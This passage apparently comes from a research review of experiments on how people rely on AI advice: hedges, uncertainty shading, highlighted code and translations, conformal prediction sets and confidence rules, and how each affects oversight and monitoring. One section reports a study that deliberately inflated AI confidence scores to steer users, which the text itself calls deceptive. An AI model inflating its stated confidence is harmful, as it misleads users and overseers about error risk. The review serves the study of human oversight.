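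*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges improve decisions. The researchers asked 404 online participants eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, with links to its sources. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers added hedges to half of the answers, chosen at random. One group saw personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

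| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Right final answers | Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with personal hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |

Participants who saw personal hedges agreed with the AI less and were right more often than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two wordings did not differ reliably on either measure, so it is uncertain whether using "I" works better. If it does, one possible reason is that 21% of participants who saw personal hedges attributed the AI's uncertainty to its own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones.

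The personal hedges seem to have improved accuracy by making participants warier of the AI in general. They couldn't have helped participants identify errors, because the researchers placed them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants who saw them were right on about 74% of the questions where the AI's answer had no hedge and 76% of those where it had one, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges.

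Hedges also prompted people to check. In the group with personal hedges, participants said they had used their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Checking can help people reject wrong answers and keep right ones, even if the hedge doesn't help them tell the two apart. A personal hedge raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92% to 89% when the AI was right.

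Being wary helped because this AI was right only half of the time, while people without it were right on 74% of the questions. If an AI is more accurate than its users, the same wariness could make them less accurate. Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

### Placing hedges where the AI is wrong

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* shows that the effect of hedging depends heavily on which outputs are hedged. In its experiment, 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person who usually couldn't see the board told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. Participants said whether they would accept each placement or step in. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

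Some participants saw the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Others saw a precise description of the piece it had placed. Two more groups saw this description with hedges added for some placements. For one group, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged wherever the model's stated probabilities showed high uncertainty. The last group saw the original message and the board.

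| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

The last column combines the acceptance rates with the 36% of placements that were right. A person who rejected every placement would score 64%, and even the best displays led to scores only slightly higher than that.

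The well-placed hedges improved selectivity, because participants accepted far fewer wrong placements and only slightly fewer right ones. Every hedged placement was wrong, but participants still accepted 34% of them. They gave the hedges too little weight, although they had no way of knowing that the hedges were perfectly reliable.

The model's own uncertainty was a much poorer guide to which placements were wrong. Hedges based on it appeared on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged placements were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate for all placements. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right placements by 18 points and of wrong ones by only 7. Either fall could be due to chance, but people shown these hedges were clearly worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than people shown well-placed hedges. If hedges don't track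 the AI's errors and people have no way to check, hedging mostly lowers acceptance.

### A score for the answer, each step or each word

A single hedge or percentage covers a whole answer, but a long answer can mix reliable claims with doubtful ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. They adapted Kim and colleagues' method, with eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, links to sources and a built-in web search. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written the answers in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. None of the 192 participants worked in medicine.

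The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48, which saw the same answers with different displays:

- One group saw no information about uncertainty.
- Another saw a bar showing how uncertain the model said it was about the whole answer.
- A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning, which linked its main claim to arguments for and against it and gave a percentage for each.
- The last saw red shading behind each word, which was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. These participants could point at a word to see the exact figure, or hide the shading below a level they chose.

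| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed overall | Right final answers | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

No display reliably changed accuracy. The word shading increased agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, the shading would have raised their accuracy from about 79% to 84%. But the gain would have come from agreeing with the AI more often, with no improvement in their ability to catch errors.

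Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. Some participants said the shading guided their attention to words that needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

Participants who saw scores for each step agreed with the AI as often as those who saw no scores, but they checked its answers less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also more likely to say they had based their final answer on the AI's. The researchers think these participants treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence.

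Some of the lost checking may have been unnecessary. Participants who saw scores for each step searched the web for about 16% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, while the group without scores showed no reliable difference between the two. But participants who saw step scores still accepted 52% of the wrong answers, as many as people who saw no scores. Less outside checking also makes an operator's overrides less useful for monitoring, because a decline in the AI's accuracy shows up in overrides only if the operator has other evidence.

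Scores for the whole answer and scores for each step both lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers. This was probably an improvement, since participants without scores rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 but were right only two thirds of the time. But the lower confidence did not lead to better answers.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in other ways. The model generated its own uncertainty estimates for the answer and the steps, while the shading came from token probabilities. Only the diagram included arguments against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues also left the model's scores uncalibrated, to reflect what real systems might show. Such scores often indicate too much confidence when the answer is wrong, so better ones might have helped more.

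### Highlighting doubtful code

A word's probability mainly measures how predictable it was, not whether it is correct. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a new variable in a program. Many names would work equally well, so each has a low probability, and a display that marks improbable tokens will draw attention to a harmless choice. The same display may leave a predictable mistake unmarked.

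To find a better basis for highlighting, the researchers compared highlighting improbable tokens with highlighting tokens that programmers were likely to change. Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each corrected three short pieces of code written by Codex, an OpenAI model available in 2022. They worked once with each kind of highlighting and once with none, and had up to ten minutes per task. The researchers used unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's output, to measure whether the code worked.

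| Marks | Average time | Unit tests passed | Characters added | Usefulness of marks (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | 149 | – |
| Improbable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 122 | 2.9 |
| Tokens likely to be changed | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 92 | 3.9 |

Programmers were reliably faster with marks on likely changes than with marks on improbable tokens. They also passed more tests, but the study had so few people that this difference could be due to chance. The time limit lowered all the scores. Programmers ran out of time on 70% of the tasks without marks or with marks on improbable tokens, compared with 44% of those with marks on likely changes.

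The programmers largely disregarded the marks on improbable tokens but acted on a more useful signal, marks on tokens likely to be changed. They changed 26% of the improbable tokens when they were marked and 23% when they were not. One programmer said there were so many marks that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Marking the tokens likely to be changed raised the share that programmers changed from 47% to 65%.

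But the good signal was more accurate than a real tool's would be. To create it, Vasconcelos and colleagues had other programmers correct the same code, and marked the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. A commercial tool would have to predict changes to new code from past edits to other code.

Even accurate marks may encourage people to stop looking too soon. In one task, the only marked token was an unwanted "0". Deleting it was enough to pass every unit test, but the program still failed in a special case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw this mark missed the special case, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted their code sooner. These numbers are too small to show that the mark caused the early submissions.

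In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They generally disliked the idea of one score for a whole piece of code. Some also complained that they could not tell from a mark whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

### Highlighting doubtful translations

Professional translators often correct machine translations, and Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether marking doubtful words helps them. In the main task, 24 translators corrected social media posts and biomedical abstracts that a program had translated from English into Italian or Dutch. They worked with one of four displays, which gave three translators per display in each language:

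- no marks;
- marks on words about which the translation model was uncertain, judged by how much their probabilities varied over ten runs with random parts of the model switched off;
- marks from another program, trained on errors that people had labelled;
- marks on words that at least two out of three other translators had changed.

None of the marks made translators consistently faster. Compared with their later work without marks, about two thirds of the translators who had marks were slower on the biomedical texts, and about two thirds were faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may spend a long time searching for the right terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly fix problems of style in a casual post.

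Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with the marks as without them, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. Only three people in each language worked without marks, so individual habits could explain much of this difference.

Translators might edit a marked word simply because it is marked, so the researchers compared the marks with edits by translators who had not seen them. These translators were 2.8 times as likely to edit text marked using the model's uncertainty as unmarked text in Italian, and 1.8 times as likely in Dutch. For randomly placed marks, the figures were 1.2 and 1.1. The model's uncertainty therefore gave some information about where the problems were.

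The marks helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had secretly planted, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Translators who saw marks corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators who didn't. The marks based on the model's uncertainty covered every planted error in both languages. Ratings of overall translation quality differed little between the displays, perhaps because a few serious errors have little effect on the average.

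Yet most translators said the marks had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some found them distracting, and some said they had disregarded them and checked every sentence. The results on the planted errors suggest the marks helped more than the translators realised, so operators' own reports of whether they ignore a display may be misleading.

### Pictures and ranked levels

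A picture can show uncertainty without requiring people to interpret a probability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2023), compared two visual displays in an online experiment. Participants forecast college admissions with a model's help, in easier and harder versions of the task. How much they relied on the model depended on the task's difficulty and the model's uncertainty. The researchers concluded that ordinal displays, which show uncertainty as ordered levels, are more likely to help people match their reliance to the model's uncertainty.

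That is evidence about reliance, and better-matched reliance does not always improve decisions, as the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed.

Other visual displays of uncertainty have shown some promise. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which people estimated house prices with the help of an AI. The AI showed its uncertainty as a quantile dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equally likely outcome and a wider spread means more uncertainty. The chart made people slow down and think more analytically. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Lee and Tok (2025) in which people performed better when a display showed uncertainty as distance on a map of how the model groups similar cases.

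Pictures can also mislead. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026), a study of ways to display predictions of Alzheimer's disease, notes that clinicians may misjudge a model's confidence if its predictions for different levels of severity look alike.

Results from daily work are also mixed. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a decision aid on the job. The researchers expected drivers to trust and use the aid more if it gave more detailed estimates without showing its errors, and less if it gave ranges. The results only partly supported this, and different ways of presenting the uncertainty did not have uniform effects on trust and reliance.

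### Exaggerated scores

If people give an AI's confidence too little weight, a designer could compensate by overstating it. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks with two possible answers each: identifying the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, detecting sarcasm, and predicting income from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then adjust their response. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI's and was roughly calibrated.

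The researchers first recorded how 246 people responded to the unexaggerated advice. People adjusted their response only about half the time, and their accuracy improved much less than it could have. On the paintings, for example, the advice was right 90% of the time but raised people's accuracy only from 64% to 76%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then trained a model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much. They used it to choose the amount of exaggeration that should help most. Their rule changes the odds of the recommended answer:

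shown odds = e^β × (real odds)^α

With α = 1 and β = 0, people see the real score. Raising β to 1 changes a real score of 60% to 80%, 90% to 96%, and one just above 50% to 73%. The recommended answer stays the same. The researchers chose a rule with a large β, so it raised moderate scores the most. They infer that advice has little effect on people until its confidence reaches a certain level.

They tested this rule with 50 new US participants per task, showing some the real scores and others the exaggerated ones. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with larger gains on the paintings and photographs, where the advice was more accurate. When they repeated the test with 100 people in Britain, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the photographs. The improvement was statistically significant across the two countries combined.

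Exaggerating the scores helps only if people should be following the advice more. If exaggeration makes someone switch to the AI's answer in an extra fifth of disagreements, regardless of whether the AI is right, their accuracy will change by a fifth of the gap between the AI's accuracy and their own. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' city task, the advice was right 87% of the time and people 71%, so the gain would be about 3 percentage points. In the later city experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and people about 65%, so the gain would be only 1 point. In that experiment, exaggerated scores reduced the benefit of the AI's help. If an AI is less accurate than its users, such indiscriminate switching would lower their accuracy.

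Exaggeration also deceives the user. Someone who sees 80% on outputs that are right 60% of the time believes the risk of error is half its real size, and a doctor might skip a second test because of that. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead people and say their methods are not suitable for practical use. Deliberate exaggeration fits badly with the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to interpret a system's outputs correctly.

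Exaggerating the scores doesn't change their order, so an operator who reviews the lowest-scoring outputs will still review the same ones. But the average score no longer equals the AI's accuracy, and fixed cutoffs stop working. If the lowest possible score is 73%, an operator told to check everything below 70% will check nothing. Software could keep the real scores for monitoring, but operators would then see different scores from the people who monitor the AI.

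The benefit may also fade with experience. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers and assumed that people's responses to the scores would stay the same. People who see outcomes can learn to correct the scores. Li and Steyvers' participants largely did so within 50 cases, though the scores they saw were unusually informative. Once operators have learned to read 80% as 60%, they will discount moderate confidence as before.

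The operator could end up worse off than with unexaggerated scores. In the example above, real scores from 90% to 99% all appear between 96% and 99.6%, where differences are harder to notice. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that their fact-checkers' accuracy would fall slightly below its original level once they had learned what the exaggerated scores meant. Operators may also trust the AI less overall, as Li, Yang and colleagues' participants did when they learned that an AI was overconfident.

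## Does different information, or a different division of work, help more?

Showing a confidence score in a new format gives operators the same information, and they must still decide when to trust the AI. Some researchers have changed the information, for example by showing how often the AI was right on similar cases. Others have changed the operator's task so that the outcome depends less on reading the score correctly.

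### Accuracy on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone and four had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Everyone judged 10 practice cases and 40 test cases, and learned the right answer after each.

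One display showed the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals". The researchers calculated this figure by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. A decision tree uses a series of simple questions to sort people into groups with similar answers. The display showed how often the AI had been right for the person's group, such as 82.5%. The tree was a fairly weak guide, since it correctly predicted whether the AI had made an error only 66% of the time.

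The last three columns of the table are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's statistical models. A "high" signal means both the confidence score and the similar-case accuracy were above 80%.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong and the signal was high | Followed it when it was wrong and the signal was low |
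|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 96% | 94% | 50% |
| Prediction and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 48% |

Participants who knew the AI's overall accuracy followed it more often, but their decisions were no better. Those who saw its confidence score were reliably more accurate than people working alone, by 4.5 percentage points, as were those who saw its accuracy on similar cases, by 3.5 points. Compared with seeing only the prediction, the gains were 3.5 points for the confidence score and 2.5 points for similar-case accuracy. With about 55 people in each group, the first gain is borderline statistically significant and the second could easily be chance.

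*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a medical journal article by several of the same researchers, makes a stronger claim than the 2025 paper, which claims only a slight advantage for similar-case information. The 2026 abstract reports that this information improved decisions and was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The 2025 results don't support the second claim. On those errors, participants who saw the similar-case accuracy followed the AI more often than participants who saw only its prediction. They followed it slightly less often than those who saw the confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. The abstract also doesn't mention the confidence score, which did at least as well overall.

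The experiment was not a good test of which signal is better, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases on which the two agreed. If one was above 80%, so was the other, so participants received much the same warning in two forms. A better test would use cases where the signals conflict. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence for self-employed people under 30 but was right about only 70 of the last 100 such people. Only the record of past outcomes would reveal that the AI was overconfident.

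That record can also go out of date. If the AI's accuracy for the group falls to 50%, the display will still show 70% until someone collects new outcomes and updates it. An organisation that audits its AI could supply these figures.

A designer can also describe in words where the AI tends to fail. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, wrote such descriptions for tasks with reviews, satellite images and birds. According to one, the AI was only 40% accurate for reviews of fewer than 50 words, and according to another, it confused glaciers with clouds 80% of the time. A description like the second one shows the operator what kind of mistake to look for, which a percentage alone does not.

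### How conformal prediction builds a list of answers

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that is longer when the AI is less sure. Designers usually build it with a method called conformal prediction. They first choose how often the list should contain the right answer, written as 1 − α, and then find a threshold from cases that the AI did not see in training:

1. For each of n such cases, subtract the probability that the AI gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the AI did badly.
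2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
3. For a new case, do the same subtraction for every possible answer, and list each answer whose result does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose there are nine such cases, and the AI gave their right answers probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives results from 0.05 to 0.90. For lists that contain the right answer 80% of the time, the cutoff is the eighth-smallest result, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That result is 0.70, so the list will include every answer to which the AI gives a probability of at least 30%.

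| AI's probabilities for a new image | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Cat 85%, dog 10%, fox 5% | Cat |
| Dog 40%, fox 35%, cat 25% | Dog, fox |
| Cat 25%, dog 25%, fox 25%, bear 25% | Empty |

The method works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. In eight of those places, it does not exceed the eighth old result, so the list has an 80% chance of including the right answer. This holds however bad the AI is, although a bad AI's lists will usually be longer.

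The guarantee holds on average over many cases, not for each one. The empty set in the table has no chance of containing the right answer, even though the method guarantees 80% overall. Sets could contain the right answer for 97.5% of 800 easy cases and only 60% of 200 hard ones, and still meet a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also averages over the possible choices of old cases. With only nine of them, the true rate could easily be 70% or 90%. The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the old ones, for example after a hospital changes its scanner.

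A list can also contain the right answer without being sensible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared an AI's prediction sets for images of abnormal cervical cells with the sets of labels that several experts gave. The AI's sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a more basic problem: theory does not settle how a person should use the list. An operator who knows that the AI gives "dog" 65% and "fox" 31% can combine those probabilities with their own evidence. The list "dog, fox" is the same whether the probabilities are 65% and 31% or 40% and 35%, so an operator who sees only the list cannot tell how much evidence it takes to prefer "fox".

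### Trials of prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), 450 online participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was. Participants learned the right answer after every case.

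| Task | AI's first choice right | Average length of prediction set | Improvement over lists of three (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Participants were reliably more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of three on every task. For emotions, they scored 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists, but they would have scored 67.2% by copying the AI's first choice. Copying the AI's first choice would also have beaten using the sets for names. The sets did not consistently save time.

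People gained most when the set held only one answer. A fixed list of three hides the AI's confidence in such cases, so participants who saw one had to consider alternatives that the AI rated very unlikely. Showing the AI's first choice with a confidence score would also have revealed that confidence, but no group saw this. The trial therefore shows that people can use the length of a list, but it didn't test whether a list helps more than a score.

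Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no AI. The others saw the AI's first choice with its probability, its top ten choices with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 images with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which were not in the images they used to set the threshold for the prediction sets.

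| Images | AI's first choice right | Average set length | No AI | First choice with score | Ten choices with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 40% | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 100% | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 0% | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 10% | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

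The best display depended on whether the AI's first choice was right. When it was right, a set of possible answers only added wrong ones to consider, and participants did best with the first choice alone. When it was usually wrong, the set helped because it still contained the right answer about 90% of the time. Participants who saw a first choice that was always wrong did worse than those with no AI.

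Across all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without the AI, 63% with its first choice, 64% with ten choices and 66% with a set. Those averages depend on the mix of images, and the researchers deliberately included many that were hard for the AI. In ordinary use, where most first choices are right, a score might help more than a set.

The guarantee no longer applied to distorted images, but the sets kept their high success rate by growing much longer. For images that were hard for the AI, the median length rose from 15 answers without distortion to between 41 and 63 with it. Software could therefore monitor the AI by tracking the sets' average length. This measure has the same weakness as an average confidence score, because the sets will not grow if the AI is confidently wrong about the new cases.

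### Requiring a choice from the list

All these participants could reject the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested what happens when people can't. Its 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgements about distorted photographs of things from 16 categories. The strict version required them to choose an answer from the list, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and pick something else.

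People did better under the strict version at every useful setting of the threshold. Working alone, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the AI. When people could choose an answer outside the set, they missed a right answer inside it more often than they found one outside it.

Under the strict design, operators don't have to judge when to trust the AI, which they did badly in other experiments. The designer makes that judgement by choosing the threshold. Shorter sets make the choice easier but exclude the right answer more often. When a set contains only one answer, the AI has in effect made the decision, so the strict design includes a form of selective automation.

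The drawback is that some people who would have been right alone are now forced to be wrong. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to keep the frequency of this harm below a level the designer chooses. Using data from two earlier studies with people, they found that reducing the harm also reduced accuracy.

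Requiring operators to choose from the AI's set also removes one way to detect when the sets are missing the right answer. An operator who notices that the right diagnosis is missing cannot record it, so there is no override rate to monitor. If the AI gets worse and its sets omit the right answer more often, only an audit will reveal it. The design also fits poorly with the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to override a high-risk system.

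The same idea can work for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people fought a wildfire in a game by choosing which burning tile to treat next. An AI rated every tile, and players could choose only those rated close enough to the best one. A setting ε, between 0 and 1, controlled how close the rating had to be. At 1, players could choose any burning tile, and near 0, they could almost always choose only the tile the AI rated highest.

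With this help, players scored about 30% better than people playing alone and just over 2% better than the AI. Most of the gain over playing alone therefore came from the AI. These sets have no coverage guarantee, and the designer has to find the best ε by measuring how people perform at different settings. The researchers expect the approach to be most useful when people have information that the AI lacks, such as what a patient tells a doctor.

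### Withholding the answer when the AI is unsure

If answers that the AI is unsure about mislead people, a system could withhold those answers. The image-labelling results offer some support for this. On hard distorted images with the longest sets, people without the AI were right 52.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for those who saw its first choice. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for such images. But their experiment didn't test a system that withheld only some answers, and withholding an answer would itself reveal that the AI was unsure.

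The fact-checking experiment came closer to a direct test. Hiding the AI's probability on the cases it left to people did almost no harm, but it didn't help either.

Withholding the AI's answers below a confidence cutoff helps only if people do better on those cases alone than with the AI's answer. The AI's score must separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the operator must be good at the low-scoring cases. Both people and GPT-5-mini did poorly on the cases where GPT-5-mini was least confident, but people did worse, so hiding its answers there would have removed the more accurate source. This design does not need the operator's stated confidence, but someone has to measure the operator's accuracy to set the cutoff.

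### Taking the more confident answer

Under another rule, the person and the AI each give an answer and a confidence rating, and the system adopts the answer with the higher rating. This rule can be ideal for a choice between two options. If the options were equally likely at the start and the two parties have independent evidence, multiplying the odds always favours the more confident party's answer, so the rule picks the same answer without the multiplication. In the earlier odds example, both methods favour "true".

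*Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 100 online participants. In each of 100 trials, participants steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which one responded with less delay. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence rating, and could then revise their own answer. The program adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time. The AI was also right 70% of the time.

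The AI's confidence ratings came from an earlier group of participants. For some people, the ratings came from participants whose confidence distinguished right from wrong answers relatively well (an AUROC of at least 0.65). For others, they came from participants whose confidence was barely informative (0.55 or less). The paper calls this difference "calibration".

With the more informative ratings, the rule was right 64.3% of the time, and participants' own final answers were right 60.2% of the time. Elsewhere the paper reports that the rule was 75.0% accurate with the same AI. The 64.3% figure probably covers only trials where the person and the AI disagreed. If each is independently right 70% of the time, they disagree on 42% of trials and are both right on 49%. The rule's total accuracy would then be 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.643, or 76%, close to the reported 75.0%. If so, the rule's advantage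 of about 4 points when they disagree is less than 2 points over all trials.

With the less informative ratings, the rule was 70.5% accurate, about the same as either party alone. When the two disagreed, the rule sometimes chose the AI's answer only because the AI's rating was too high.

This experiment also gave the rule favourable conditions. The AI's ratings came from people doing the same task, so a 4 from the AI meant roughly the same as a 4 from a person. The researchers excluded 20 participants who were right less than 65% of the time or gave nearly the same rating throughout. In real use, the operator's confidence and the AI's have to be calibrated on the same scale. If an AI reports 95% for answers that are right 70% of the time, it will overrule an operator who reports 85% and is right 85% of the time. An overconfident operator causes the opposite error. Under this rule, the fact-checkers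 would have won many disagreements they should have lost.

### Judging first and waiting

Some procedures leave the decision with the operator but try to make them think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with about 200 online participants. People had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it if they wanted it. These procedures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

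A ten-second wait on each of 1,000 cases takes nearly three hours, so a system can save time by interrupting people only when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* tested this approach on 30 members of the public answering science questions and 20 doctors making diagnoses. Forced pauses at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not stop people from following it when it is wrong. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), accuracy rose between participants' first and final answers in every case where the AI was right, and fell in every case where it was wrong. Overall, accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but participants would have scored 80% by copying the AI, which was right in 12 of 15 cases.

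Asking experts to answer before they see the AI's output can also make them too reluctant to change their minds. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer first almost never changed their answers. People may defend an answer more once they have committed to it. Most experiments on reliance ask for a first answer, so some of the underweighting of advice that researchers report may come from this procedure.

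For monitoring, though, an operator's answer given before the AI's output appears is very useful, because the AI cannot have influenced it. Suppose the operator is right 85% of the time on a two-option task, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 22% of cases. If the AI's error rate doubles to 20%, disagreement will rise to 29%, even if the operator has become complacent about accepting advice. Detecting that rise would take about 600 cases before the change and 600 after. An organisation could ask for a first answer on only a random sample of cases, to avoid delaying the rest.

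### Better decisions or only different reliance

Several of these designs changed how often people followed the AI without improving their decisions. For example, in a set of visual puzzles from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone were right 24.6% of the time, and those with an AI's answer were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Adding the AI's probability, a written explanation or a heatmap made no detectable difference to accuracy. But people who saw the probability avoided more of the AI's errors than those who saw the explanation, and also rejected more of its good advice. They recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2%, and agreed with 75.8% of its right ones, compared with 84.2%.

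| Design | Compared with | Accuracy | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | AI's prediction only | No detectable change | Higher |
| Similar-case accuracy | AI's prediction only | 2.5 points higher, could be chance | Higher when the figure was high, lower when it was low |
| Prediction set, free choice | Three most likely answers | Higher on all three tasks | Close to how often the set was right |
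| Prediction set, free choice | First choice with a score | Higher on hard images, lower on easy distorted ones | Many right answers in the set missed |
| Prediction set, compulsory choice | Free choice | Higher | Fixed by the designer |
| More confident answer wins | Operator's own final answer | About 4 points higher, probably in disagreements only | Fixed by the rule |
| Judging first or waiting | Advice shown at once | No clear gain | Lower |

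The two designs with the clearest gains over the operator's own choice, the compulsory set and the confidence rule, both take away the operator's decision about when to trust the AI, so the designer's assumptions matter more than the operator's habits. A threshold or rule based on last year's cases will stay the same after the AI becomes less accurate, and the operator will have less power to resist it. Apart from the image-labelling study, these trials tested the designs while the AI's accuracy stayed the same, so they provide little evidence of how well each design would protect people if the AI got worse.
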